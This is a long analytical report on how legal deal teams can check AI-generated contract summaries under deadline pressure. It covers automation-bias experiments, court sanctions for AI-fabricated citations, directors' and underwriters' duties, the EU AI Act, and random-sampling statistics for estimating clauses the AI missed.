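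These results seem to conflict with a flight-simulator study by Skitka and colleagues (2000). According to Kupfer and colleagues, people held responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the automation more and made better decisions.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks. The hiring experiment had only about 30 people in each group, and its 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the responsibility message runs from 3.9 fewer detail pages to 8.2 more. The warning's increase of 6.9 pages lies inside that interval, so the two messages may work equally well.

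The inequality p × d × L > c suggests another explanation. A warning raises the reader's estimate of p, the chance of an error, while responsibility raises the part of the loss that falls on the reader. If the reader thinks the tool is almost never wrong, checking still has almost no expected benefit, even with a larger personal loss. If this explanation is right, accountability should work best with people who already know that the tool makes mistakes. The hiring experiment did not test the two messages together.

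Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people did better when they had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer for the result. This does not fully explain their own finding, because they told the responsibility group to expect questions about its reasoning. They also point out that people in laboratories expect to be evaluated whatever the instructions say. The basic group may therefore have felt accountable already, in which case a paragraph about data protection law would have added little.

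A partner can ask an associate to show the contract clause behind an entry in the summary. This seems more promising than a general reminder of professional responsibility, because the associate knows the partner, expects the question and has to open the contract to answer it. No experiment described here tests this practice. It would fail under a deadline if the partner stopped asking, or if the associate copied the clause reference from the summary.

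### Does a more detailed summary lead to more checking?

The same hiring experiment compared an overview page that gave each applicant a single matching score with one that rated education, abilities and personality separately. This resembles the choice between a summary that labels a contract "low risk" and one that reports its termination, assignment and exclusivity terms.

People who saw a single score spent 106 seconds on the overview page for the first job and 63 seconds for the second, while people who saw three detailed ratings spent 181 and 106 seconds. Otherwise, both groups checked about as much and chose about as many suitable applicants. The extra time probably went on reading three ratings instead of one.

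In *Check the box!*, the detailed overview did not lead people to open more profiles, so the results do not support the paper's recommendation to use less aggregated data to reduce automation bias. A deal team may prefer a detailed summary for other reasons, such as finding the right clause more quickly, but it should not expect the format alone to make lawyers open the contract.

The experiment may also have understated automation bias because the researchers removed four people who had worked unusually fast on both jobs. Some of them may have been the kind of participant who accepts an AI rating without checking it.

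### Practice on known failures

Experiencing a tool's mistakes may change people's behaviour more than reading about them. Kupfer and colleagues describe research, including a 2008 study by Bahner's team, in which people learned to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Those who saw the aid fail during training relied on it less in the later test and checked its advice more.

In Skitka's crew experiment, people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the aid did better than people who were only told to verify it. A firm's instruction to check everything may therefore be less effective without an explanation of how reviewers come to miss errors. Sullivan & Cromwell gave its lawyers both such an instruction and training modules, but still filed a faulty motion.

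For deal work, a firm could have the tool summarise a few contracts from a finished transaction and ask lawyers to find the errors. The errors should include a missing amendment as well as a misquotation. Lawyers who practise only on invented clauses might learn to open links but not to search for a side letter that the summary left out. In the hiring experiment, the warned group checked more but didn't look where the errors were.

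Teams can usually spare an hour for each reviewer to practice before a deal, but that hour is hard to justify once the data room is open. Reviewers added in the final week will therefore tend to have had no practice. The benefit could also fade when a new version of the tool makes fewer or different mistakes, so the exercise would need updating.

### Planted errors

A manager can add a few false entries to a summary, much as airports insert test images, and count how many the reviewers catch. The share caught is an estimate of d, the chance that a check finds an error, which is otherwise hard to know because nobody has a list of the errors everyone missed.

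The estimate is rough when there are only a few planted errors. If a reviewer catches seven out of ten, the best estimate of d is 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. Ten planted errors are enough to show that a reviewer who misses them all has a problem, but a reviewer who catches eight may be no better than one who catches six.

Planted errors also have to resemble real mistakes. *Real-World Summarization* used a very prominent false statement, which could identify people who were barely reading but did not show whether someone would notice a condition missing from the summary. To test whether reviewers catch omissions, a manager would have to delete a true item from the summary, such as a reference to an amendment, and see whether a reviewer finds it in the data room.

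People may look harder when they know that some errors have been planted, because they then have a reason to expect errors. None of the experiments here tests this, because the researchers used planted errors to measure reviewers or exclude inattentive ones. In a real deal, a planted error that everyone misses could end up in the memo to the client, so someone outside the review has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before the summary goes further. That person may be too busy to do this the night before signing.

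### Ranking the practices

The table lists the practices by strength of evidence, strongest first. The times are rough estimates for a review of 300 contracts by five lawyers, not results from the experiments. They assume 12 minutes to read the relevant parts of a contract, 90 seconds to follow a link and 30 seconds to read an explanation.

| Practice | Evidence that people catch more errors | Added hours | Tested under time pressure? |
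|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Several experiments show less acceptance of wrong advice, but overall accuracy often stays the same | 5 if lawyers would read the contracts anyway; otherwise 60 | Yes, with fairly good results |
| Source links | One large experiment supports them; highlights reduced the errors caught in a smaller one | 7.5 | No |
| Practice on failures | More checking in process-control simulations | 5 | No |
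| Error warning | More checking in the hiring experiment, but no better decisions | Under 1 | No |
| Accountability | Positive in a flight simulator; no detectable effect in the hiring experiment | 5 if lawyers record the clause they relied on | No |
| Second AI | High accuracy on citations, but no test of whether human reviewers catch more | 3 if it flags 15 contracts | No |
| Uncertainty marks | Mixed | 3 if the tool marks 15 contracts | No |
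| Planted errors | Useful for measurement; effect on catches unknown | 2 for ten plants | No |
| Second human reader | No benefit from two-person crews; an independent reading may do better | 60 | No |
| Explanations | More acceptance of wrong answers, unless they make checking easier | 2.5 | Yes, with poor results |

An error warning takes the least time, followed by planted errors, explanations, and then a second AI or uncertainty marks. Practice and a written record of the clause take longer, and source links take longer still. Answering before seeing the AI's answer and adding a second human reader take the most time if they require someone to read contracts that nobody would otherwise open.

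A "no" in the last column means that none of the experiments described here compared the practice with and without time pressure. The students in the highlighting study had two minutes per answer and the recruiters had ten minutes per job, but everyone in each study had the same limit. So we can't tell from these studies whether a link or a warning would still help a lawyer who has half the usual time.

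## How much checking do professional duties require, and does a deadline excuse less?

Professional duties require a reasonable amount of checking, which depends on the tool, the task and what is at stake. They rarely require anyone to read every document behind an AI summary. A deadline can in principle reduce the checking required, but judges have given it little weight when the missing check would have taken minutes or the lawyer could have asked for more time. Almost all of their rulings on AI errors concern court filings, so it is less clear how they would treat a rushed deal.

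### What do lawyers have to verify?

The guidance closest to deal work comes from the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary body that writes model conduct rules for US lawyers. Each state adopts its own version, which binds the lawyers licensed there. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies the model rules to generative AI. The opinion is not binding, as Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* points out, but a Delaware court drew on it in November 2026.

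Under the ABA opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may need to check less if the tool was designed for legal work, especially if past experience with it gives good reason to trust its results. In one of the opinion's examples, which is close to due diligence, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate.

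The example doesn't specify how large the smaller set should be. If a tool got one summary in ten wrong, a lawyer who tested it on ten contracts would find no errors about 35 per cent of the time, and one who tested it on 30 would find none about 4 per cent of the time. The test contracts also have to resemble the rest. The Bloomberg Government commentary warns that tools trained on standard commercial contracts will miss subtle risks in specialised provisions.

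Lawyers should also be careful with the allowance for legal tools. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in Philadelphia penalised a lawyer for a motion with eight fake citations, which came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools".

Under the ABA's official comments on its competence rule, the stakes also matter, and complex transactions ordinarily need more extensive treatment than simpler matters.

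In England, the main authority is the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), in which two judges considered two cases together. In the first, according to Mosby in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, a barrister cited several non-existent cases and could not satisfactorily explain how this had happened. In the second, a solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done with AI.

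In *R (Ayinde) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2025), the judges held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or go to court. The duty also applies when they rely on someone else's AI research, just as they would be responsible for using a trainee's work. ICLR classes the judgment in its law reports as guidance on these duties and on the courts' powers when lawyers breach them.

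*Ayinde* is relevant to deals because it refers to advice, and most of a deal lawyer's work never reaches a court. For a contract summary, the authoritative source would be the contract. But the judges were dealing with legal research and did not consider how many of 300 contracts a lawyer must open. The second case has a fairly obvious parallel in a deal, since a buyer's staff could send their law firm an AI summary that the firm then repeats in its report.

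### Does a short deadline excuse a missing check?

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure binds anyone who files a document in a federal civil case. A lawyer who signs a brief certifies that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. The lawyer must first make an "inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". In a 1983 note, the committee that drafted the rule said these circumstances include how much time the signer had and whether the signer depended on another lawyer.

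In *Davis v. Marion County Superior Court Juvenile Detention Center* (S.D. Ind. 2025), a lawyer mainly blamed a three-day deadline for his citing two cases that did not exist. His paralegal had drafted the brief, and he filed it at 11 p.m. on the due date without reviewing it carefully. The magistrate judge rejected the excuse. The lawyer had known about the dispute for weeks, and he subscribed to a legal database where he could have checked the citations in a few minutes. The court had also found a fake citation itself in less time than he had to write the brief.

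The judge did not establish that AI had produced the false citations, and did not think it mattered, because the lawyer had to check them wherever they came from. His ruling was a recommendation, so a district judge makes the final decision on a penalty.

A Pennsylvania lawyer made a similar argument in *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations*. He had rushed to file a motion because he believed his time to object was about to expire. Judge Kai Scott replied that the lawyer could have requested an extension, which the court "would have readily granted". According to extracts in *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, he had practised for nearly 40 years, mainly on business matters. He told the court that he had checked the citations with an AI-assisted research tool. Scott fined him $5,000,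 twice the penalty for his first offence.

Personal stress has not been a sufficient excuse either. National Law Review's *Judge Issues Public Admonition + $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations* describes a Kansas patent case in which a lawyer with personal difficulties used ChatGPT for the first time and never made the checks he had intended. He filed by the deadline without asking for an extension or for help from the other lawyers on the case. Judge Julie Robinson was sympathetic, but fined him $5,000 and revoked his permission to appear in her court.

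In these cases, the judges in effect measured the burden of a check by the minutes it would have taken. In the earlier example, the cost of a 12-minute check rose from $120 to $1,000 because the lawyer had a more valuable use for the time. A judge would probably disregard the extra $880 if the lawyer could have started earlier, called in a colleague or obtained more time.

Negligence law has a formula much like p × d × L > c. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless when

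B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the chance of harm without it and L the resulting loss. Hand's L includes losses that fall on other people, so an associate could not leave out the client's share. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, and a lawyer's liability usually depends on what a reasonably competent lawyer would have done.

A deadline should be a stronger excuse for missing a side letter, which can take hours to find, than for a false citation. A buyer's lawyer who needs an extension must also get the seller's agreement rather than ask a judge, and the seller may prefer to sell to someone else.

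A lawyer who runs out of time can still tell the client what remains unchecked. The ABA's model rules allow a lawyer to narrow the work if this is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. For example, the lawyer could explain in a memo that the team compared 80 of the 300 contracts with their summaries but did not search for amendments, and the client could then decide whether to sign. If the lawyer presents all 300 summaries as reviewed, the client has not given informed consent to the narrower review.

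### Who is responsible for a draft that someone else wrote?

Judges disagree more about lawyers who receive a faulty draft from a colleague than about those who write one. In US federal courts, a lawyer from another state often has to work with local counsel, a lawyer already admitted to that court. Local counsel may sign a brief that the other lawyer wrote, sometimes shortly before the deadline.

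Law360 reported in November 2026 that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware had found that three lawyers broke professional conduct rules after a brief cited authorities invented by AI. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but did not fine the third, local counsel, who accepted responsibility for the brief's errors and said he had received it at the last minute.

It is unclear whether the late arrival of the brief affected the penalty. The judge may have given more weight to his acceptance of responsibility, or to others having written the brief. At most, the late arrival helped him avoid a fine, since the judge still found that he had broken the rules. The case is therefore little comfort to a partner who receives a diligence memo an hour before a board meeting.

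In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a June 2026 case described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* (2026), a local lawyer in Mississippi discussed the substance of drafts with an out-of-state lawyer but did not check the citations. She did not know that he had used AI. After the court discovered the errors, she accepted responsibility, reviewed all of her side's filings and reported herself to the state bar. Judge Sharion Aycock found her negligent rather than dishonest, but still sanctioned her.

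An Oregon judge ordered local counsel to pay $14,205.66, 15 per cent of the other side's costs and legal fees (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Local counsel had explained that the out-of-state lawyer was mainly responsible for strategy and the most important motions. In the Philadelphia case, *Lifetime Well LLC v. Ibspot.com Inc* (2026), Judge Kearney also stressed that local lawyers swear to ensure their out-of-town colleagues follow the rules. Yet according to Mealey's, he imposed the $4,000 penalty on the lawyer who had submitted the fake citations, and ordered both that lawyer and local counsel to send the ruling to various interested parties.

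Extra signatures did not help in Kansas, where five lawyers signed the two faulty documents and all admitted that they had not verified the case law. According to National Law Review, the main author's partners never read the response he wrote with ChatGPT. An associate read it and made small changes, but nobody had asked the associate to check the citations. Each signature was a formal statement to the court, unlike a tick in a table of contracts.

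The Delaware Court of Chancery, a state court that handles many merger disputes, considered delegation in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a letter from the judge to the lawyers. On 22 January 2026, a senior partner filed a brief that he had partly drafted with AI. According to the letter, the other side pointed out fictitious citations and fabricated quotations five days later. The partner had left a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations.

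Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) recounts the court's decision of 13 November. Senior lawyers may have colleagues check citations, but the person who signs is still responsible for making sure that somebody has read the authorities and that they support the argument. The partner's first correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions, as the associate in London had done with the invented insolvency rule. The court did not accept this as a proper correction and fined the partner $2,500, which he had to pay himself.

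His firm paid nothing. It had banned unapproved AI tools in 2023, adopted a policy in 2025 that required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and trained more than 200 employees. The partner chaired its AI subcommittee and had used a tool that the firm was still testing. In Australia, by contrast, a law firm had to pay the other parties' costs in *Murray v State of Victoria* (2025) after failing to verify the output of search tools. In *M&A-I?*, Wilkie, Southee and other lawyers at Clayton Utz (2026) treat that case as a warning about missing systems for supervision and review.

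A good policy may protect a firm from a court's sanction, but lawyers may not follow it, as happened at Sullivan & Cromwell. The policy would also be a weak defence if a buyer sued over a missed contract clause, because a firm is generally liable for its lawyers' negligence in the course of their work. A missed termination right could cost a buyer millions, far more than the fine in *Leiske*, which equals about four hours of a lawyer's time at $600 an hour.

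### Can directors rely on an AI summary?

Directors must make an informed decision, but they do not have to repeat their advisers' work. The leading case on a hurried merger is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985. Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, had negotiated a sale at $55 a share. The buyer wanted an answer by Sunday evening. The board met on Saturday, listened to a 20-minute presentation and approved the sale after about two hours.

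The directors had not read the merger agreement or seen a study of the company's value. Van Gorkom had not read the agreement either when he signed it that evening at an opera event. A majority of the court held that the directors had been grossly negligent. The court noted that there was no crisis or emergency, so a real one might have justified a quicker decision. The buyer's ultimatum did not justify one, and the board still had a day left when it voted.

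Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. It also protects good-faith reliance on reports from "any other person" if the director reasonably believes the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

An AI system is not a legal person, so its summary would probably not count as expert advice by itself. A company could argue that the summary becomes an officer's report when the general counsel presents it to the board. But in *Van Gorkom*, the court refused to treat the chief executive's presentation as a protected report, partly because he did not know the main terms of the agreement he was describing. A general counsel who presents an AI summary is in a similar position if neither they nor anyone they relied on has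 read the contracts.

Directors are better protected when a law firm uses AI to prepare a memo and puts its own name to the conclusions, because the statute covers reliance on lawyers. In the hospital-bed deal, the eight directors might be protected even though the line "no material customer risk" is wrong. They could lose that protection if they knew that nobody had checked the summaries, or ignored an obvious reason to ask. The court's standard in *Van Gorkom* was "good faith, not blind, reliance".

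*Van Gorkom* is less of a financial threat to directors than it was in 1985. Since 1986, Delaware law has let companies adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty.

Australian directors can face more direct enforcement. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), known as the Centro case after the property group involved, the Federal Court considered directors who had approved annual accounts that listed roughly A$2 billion of debt as long-term when it was due within a year. The directors argued that they could rely on management and the outside auditor, PwC, who had also missed the error.

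Justice John Middleton held that the directors had breached their duties because they knew about the debts and should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice the errors. The directors pointed to the large volume of board papers, but Middleton answered that a board can control the information it receives and take more time to read it. An AI summary is one way to control the volume, but the ruling suggests it cannot replace the directors' own attention to a document they have a legal duty to approve.

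The ruling concerned annual accounts, which the law specifically assigns to directors, and an error that conflicted with facts they already knew. It does not require directors to read every contract in a data room. Australian law also presumes that reliance on a professional adviser is reasonable if the director acts in good faith and independently assesses the advice. Few directors could assess a summary of a licence they have never seen, but they can ask who checked the summary against the licence.

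Wilkie and colleagues recommend that boards ask how AI supported the diligence, what checks people made and which risks remain. This is a law firm's opinion, not a legal test, but following it would have helped the directors in the hospital-bed deal, because the one-line assurance in their board paper covered none of these points.

### Underwriters and warning signs

An underwriter is a bank that helps a company sell new shares or bonds to investors. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the underwriters of a public offering if the registration statement, the main disclosure document, contains a material misstatement or omission. Underwriters can raise a due diligence defence by proving that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe that the document was accurate.

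The burden is lighter for parts that the document attributes to an expert, such as audited accounts. For those parts, an underwriter need only show that it did not believe they were wrong and had no reasonable ground to believe so. An AI summary could not lighten the burden in this way, because the statute refers to people whose profession gives authority to their statements, and an expert must consent in writing to being named.

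In *Escott v. BarChris Construction* (1968), an early case on cursory document review, a junior lawyer reviewed the company's records for the underwriters. He read only some of the board minutes, and the only major contract he could remember seeing was an insurance policy. The underwriters mostly accepted management's answers without verifying them. The judge rejected their defence and held them responsible for their lawyers' incomplete work. The underwriters would have had much the same problem if the lawyer had instead read an AI summary of the same incomplete set of records.

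Warning signs can remove the protection for relying even on an expert's work. WorldCom, a telecommunications company, had hidden some of its costs, and its audited accounts showed that it spent a smaller share of its revenue than its main competitors on access to other companies' networks. In 2004 Judge Denise Cote held that a jury could treat this difference as a red flag that required further investigation. Contradictory summaries of the same contract would be a similar warning to a deal team.

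Underwriters have also argued that faster offerings leave them less time. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) introduced rules in the early 1980s that let companies sell securities more quickly, it accepted that underwriters would need different methods but expected those methods to be equally thorough. AI might be one such method, but its speed would not lower the standard. Underwriters could also still finish part of the investigation before an offering begins.

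These rules cover public offerings, including bonds that a buyer sells to the public to fund an acquisition, but they don't cover every acquisition. Recent regulatory statements on AI are mostly guidance. In its 2026 oversight report, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises US brokerage firms, said its members most often use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. It warned about fabricated output and suggested human review, but the report created no new duty. Bloomberg Government describes SEC enforcement against companies that exaggerate their AI capabilities, which is a separate problem from bankers trusting a wrong summary.

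### Does the EU's AI Act cover diligence tools?

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of this bias and to disregard or override the system's output. After a delay in 2026, the duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

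Most diligence tools would still fall outside Article 14. The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly if it is part of certain regulated products or has a listed use, such as hiring, credit scoring of individuals or some work for courts. Contract review for acquisitions isn't listed. The entry on justice covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts or law, and a private law firm summarising commercial contracts for a buyer is not a judicial authority.

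The same tool could become high-risk if the buyer asked it to assess the target's employees and recommend whom to dismiss. Decisions about dismissal are on the list of high-risk uses, so the system would probably fall under Article 14. Lawyers would need to check the exact use, because summarizing standard employment contracts does not involve evaluating anyone.

Even for a high-risk system, Article 14 does not specify how many outputs a person must check or how much time they must have. A separate provision requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company could satisfy much of this with a well-designed tool and a trained reviewer, and still give the reviewer one evening to check 300 contracts. The reviewer's professional duties and the company's promises to its client would mainly determine whether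 that was enough time.

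## How should a team spend its checking hours before signing?

A deal team short of time should read the most valuable contracts in full, check the AI's findings on the others against the source text, and keep some hours for a random sample of the contracts in which the AI found nothing. Without that sample, the team can't put an upper limit on how much the AI missed. Even if the sample is clean, the AI may have missed some clauses in the other contracts, so the team also has to tell the client what nobody read. The buyer may then want the seller or an insurer to carry part of the risk.

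### Sixty hours for 1,500 contracts

In a hypothetical deal, a buyer's lawyers have 60 reviewer hours before signing to find out which of the 1,500 contracts in a data room have a change-of-control clause. An AI tool has flagged 120 contracts and reported no such clause in the other 1,380.

The lawyers first read the 40 most valuable contracts in full, although the AI flagged only ten of them. At 30 minutes each, this takes 20 hours. They then check the other 110 flagged contracts against the source, which takes 11 hours at six minutes each. That leaves 29 hours for the remaining 1,350 unflagged contracts. At 12 minutes each, they can read 145 of these, chosen at random.

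The checks on flagged contracts can't replace this unflagged sample. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no procedure can set a useful limit on missed items if people check only the items a system selected. The lawyers could find all 120 flags accurate and still not know how many clauses the AI missed. The 30 unflagged contracts among the top 40 may give an early warning, but large negotiated contracts are too different from the rest to represent them.

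The team can draw the sample by numbering the 1,350 contracts and having a spreadsheet pick 145 at random. Reviewers must read all 145, including the long ones and the bad scans. Swapping a 90-page scan for a two-page order form will make the AI look better than it is. The team must also finalize the AI's list before the draw, because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees hold only if the system and the audit rules are fixed before anyone examines the sample.

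### What does a clean sample prove?

If a share q of the 1,350 contracts held a missed clause, the chance of finding none in a sample of 145 would be about (1 − q)¹⁴⁵. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − q)¹⁴⁵ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 145 × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small values of q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/145, or 2.1 per cent. In general, if a random sample of n items contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The approximation is good for samples of more than 30.

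Up to about 28 of the 1,350 contracts could still hold a missed clause, though the true number may be zero. If there were more than 28, the team would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of drawing a sample with no missed clauses. An exact calculation gives 26, because the sample covers more than a tenth of the contracts, but the rule of three is easier to use under a deadline.

Drug safety specialists use the same rule when a side effect never appears in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that anyone who reads "no events" should ask how thorough the search was. For contracts, this means asking how often a reviewer with the clause on the page would notice it. If reviewers catch only 80 per cent of missed clauses, the 145 contracts count as 0.8 × 145, or 116. The limit is then 3/116,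 or 2.6 per cent, about 35 contracts.

A catch rate of 80 per cent is not especially pessimistic. In a study published by the law firm Redgrave in June 2026, an expert decided whether documents were relevant to a legal request. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, notes that the expert later changed his mind about ten documents after seeing an AI's reasoning. If those changes were right, he had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12 per cent. Cameron adds that nobody knows whether they were right or the AI merely persuaded him. The expert's task also required more legal judgement than finding a change-of-control clause does.

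Multiplying by 0.8 only works if reviewers miss clauses roughly at random. If none of them realises that "ceases to be a member of the seller's group" describes a change of control, they will miss that wording every time, and a larger sample won't help.

A low limit on missed items can also make the search sound more complete than it was. If the team has confirmed 100 change-of-control clauses and another 28 remain, it has found 78 per cent of the 128. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a starker example, in which 1 per cent of all items are relevant and an audit shows that the missed ones make up at most 0.5 per cent of the total. The search might have found only half of the relevant items.

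Reaching a much lower limit takes a lot of reading. To rule out ten or more missed clauses with 95 per cent confidence, the lawyers would have to read about 350 of the unflagged contracts, which would take 70 hours. To rule out even one with the same confidence, they would have to read 1,283. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that choosing the documents more cleverly cannot avoid this. When there are no misses to find, the required sample grows in proportion to the size of the unflagged pile divided by the number of misses the team wants to rule out.

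### What if there are only 40 hours, or 30?

Reading the top 40 contracts and checking the flags takes 31 hours, so any cut in the total comes out of the sample first.

| Reviewer hours | Flagged contracts checked outside the top 40 | Unflagged sample | Upper limit if the sample is clean | Contracts that could hold a missed clause | The same, if reviewers catch 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
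| 60 | 110 | 145 | 2.1 per cent | 28 | 35 |
| 40 | 110 | 45 | 6.7 per cent | 90 | 113 |
| 30 | 100 | None | None | Unknown | Unknown |

Cutting the checking hours by a third more than triples the limit. With 30 hours, the team has no time for a sample and leaves ten of the flagged contracts unchecked.

With 40 hours, the lawyers could leave 55 of the least valuable flags unchecked and assume that those contracts have the clause. This would save five and a half hours, enough to raise the sample from 45 to 72 and lower the limit from 90 contracts to 56. The buyer may then ask some suppliers for consents it doesn't need. That is usually harmless, but a supplier who learns that the buyer wants its consent may ask for something in return. The AI may also have been right that a clause exists but wrong about what it requires.

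Setting the AI to flag more contracts can catch more of the relevant ones, but it can also give the team more false flags to check. In the Redgrave study, the AI found 88 per cent of the relevant documents, compared with 64 per cent for a human team using older software, but only 29 per cent of the AI's flags were correct, compared with 39 per cent of the team's. In *Results Are In*, Keeling argues that finding more relevant documents can justify the extra review. He co-wrote the study and was writing on the blog of Relativity, which sells both tools.

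If the AI in the example flagged 80 more contracts outside the top 40, checking them would take another eight hours, and the sample would shrink to 105 of the 1,270 contracts still unflagged. With a smaller sample, the team could prove less, so the limit would rise from 28 contracts to 36, even though the AI would probably have missed fewer clauses. A team that chooses its settings only to get the lowest limit may choose badly.

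### What should the team do when the sample turns up a missed clause?

Finding one missed clause in 145 contracts suggests that about nine of the 1,350 have a missed clause, with an upper limit of about 44. The lawyers should work out why the AI missed it before they read any more contracts. If the clause lets the customer terminate when the company "ceases to be a subsidiary" of its present parent, they can search all 1,350 contracts for that phrase in minutes. If the contract is a poor scan, they can check the other poor scans. These searches can quickly find several more missed clauses, but they can't set an upper limit on how many remain.

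Marsh's *Utilising AI in Due Diligence for W&I insurance*, a guide from an insurance broker, recommends that if the team finds an error in a sample, it expand the sample until it can tell whether the error was isolated or the tool needs to be reconfigured. If the tool does need to be reconfigured, the team should normally rerun it on every document and check the new results by hand.

After the rerun, the lawyers need a new random sample from the new unflagged pile. They have just adjusted the tool to catch a clause they found in the old sample, so it would be surprising if the tool missed that clause again. Catching it would show little about the contracts nobody has opened.

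A team under pressure may also be tempted to keep drawing samples until one is clean, meaning it has no misses. If about 28 contracts contain a missed clause, a single sample of 145 has a 5 per cent chance of being clean. With five independent samples, the chance that at least one is clean rises to about 23 per cent. If the first sample has one miss and the second has none, and the tool hasn't changed, the team should report one miss in 290 contracts.

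*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes the same mistake in litigation. After each batch of documents, lawyers often estimate what share of the relevant ones they have found, and they stop the first time the estimate reaches their target. In a simplified example with a target of half the relevant documents and a test sample containing ten of them, lawyers who follow this rule stop, on average, after finding only about 45 per cent.

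Checking another 145 contracts would take 29 more hours, which the team may not have. If it doesn't, the safest course is to assume the AI may have missed something in the remaining contracts and to tell the client so.

### How does litigation use these samples?

Litigators have used similar samples for years because lawsuits can involve millions of documents. Each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other's requests, and software helps to decide which ones lawyers will review. An elusion test is a random sample of the documents that the process set aside. Lewis and colleagues define elusion as the share of relevant documents in that pile, and recall as the share of all relevant documents that the process found:

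elusion = relevant documents set aside / all documents set aside

recall = relevant documents found / (relevant documents found + relevant documents missed)

The test suits collections in which relevant documents are rare, because a random sample of the whole collection might contain too few of them to estimate recall. Change-of-control clauses are often similarly rare in a data room.

Litigators have sometimes used much larger samples than a deal team has time to check. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. That is more documents than the whole data room in the example. The sample is so large because it allows for the worst case, in which half the documents are relevant. A deal team that expects hardly any missed clauses,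 and wants only an upper limit, can check far fewer documents.

An elusion test, however, covers only documents that no person reviewed, so it can't detect a relevant document that a reviewer opened and wrongly rejected. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article published by ACEDS, a professional association for litigation document specialists, shows how large the effect can be.

In one hypothetical case, reviewers mark 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and leave 4 million unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000 / 330,000, or 76 per cent. But samples of the documents they read show that 25,000 of those marked relevant were irrelevant, and 300,000 of those marked irrelevant were relevant. Recall is then 225,000 / 605,000, or 37 per cent.

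Similarly, in the Redgrave study, the human team's elusion test found no relevant documents, so the software reported 100 per cent recall. But when an expert reviewed a random sample from the whole collection, the estimated recall was 64 per cent. According to Cameron, reviewers had wrongly rejected relevant documents, and the software had then learned from their mistakes.

ACEDS reports that judges in two large US cases, over insulin prices and assaults on Uber passengers, refused to accept an elusion test alone. They ordered the defendants to also sample the documents that reviewers had accepted and rejected. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, has advised plaintiffs in both cases, and plaintiffs benefit from stricter tests, but this doesn't affect his arithmetic.

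The deal team has the same blind spot when its lawyers dismiss a flag. If they check 110 flags and reject 20 as false alarms, checking the unflagged sample won't show whether any of those rejections was wrong. A second lawyer could recheck all 20 in two hours. That would reduce the sample by ten contracts and raise its limit from 28 contracts to 30, which seems worthwhile.

### Why read the top 40 contracts in full?

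If the lawyers gave the top 40 contracts no special treatment, they would check only the ten flagged ones, which would take an hour. They would then have 19 more hours for the random sample, which could grow from 145 contracts to 240. If the lawyers found no missed clauses in it, about 17 contracts could still hold one, instead of 28. But if the company's largest customer contract were unflagged, there would be only a 17 per cent chance that anyone would read it.

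The rule of three puts an upper limit on how many contracts could contain missed clauses, but the buyer cares about how much money those clauses could cost. Suppose the 1,500 contracts bring in $100 million a year, with $75 million coming from the top 40. The other 1,460 average about $17,000 each. Even if 28 of those contained missed clauses and all 28 customers left, the company would typically lose about $480,000 a year. Losing one average contract from the top 40 would cost it almost $1.9 million a year.

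It's better to rank contracts by what the buyer would lose if each one ended, which depends on how much of the company's business relies on it and how quickly the company could replace it. This loss is the L in the inequality p × d × L > c. Revenue can be a poor guide to it. A company that makes surgical cameras might pay only $40,000 a year for a patent licence and be unable to sell a single camera without it.

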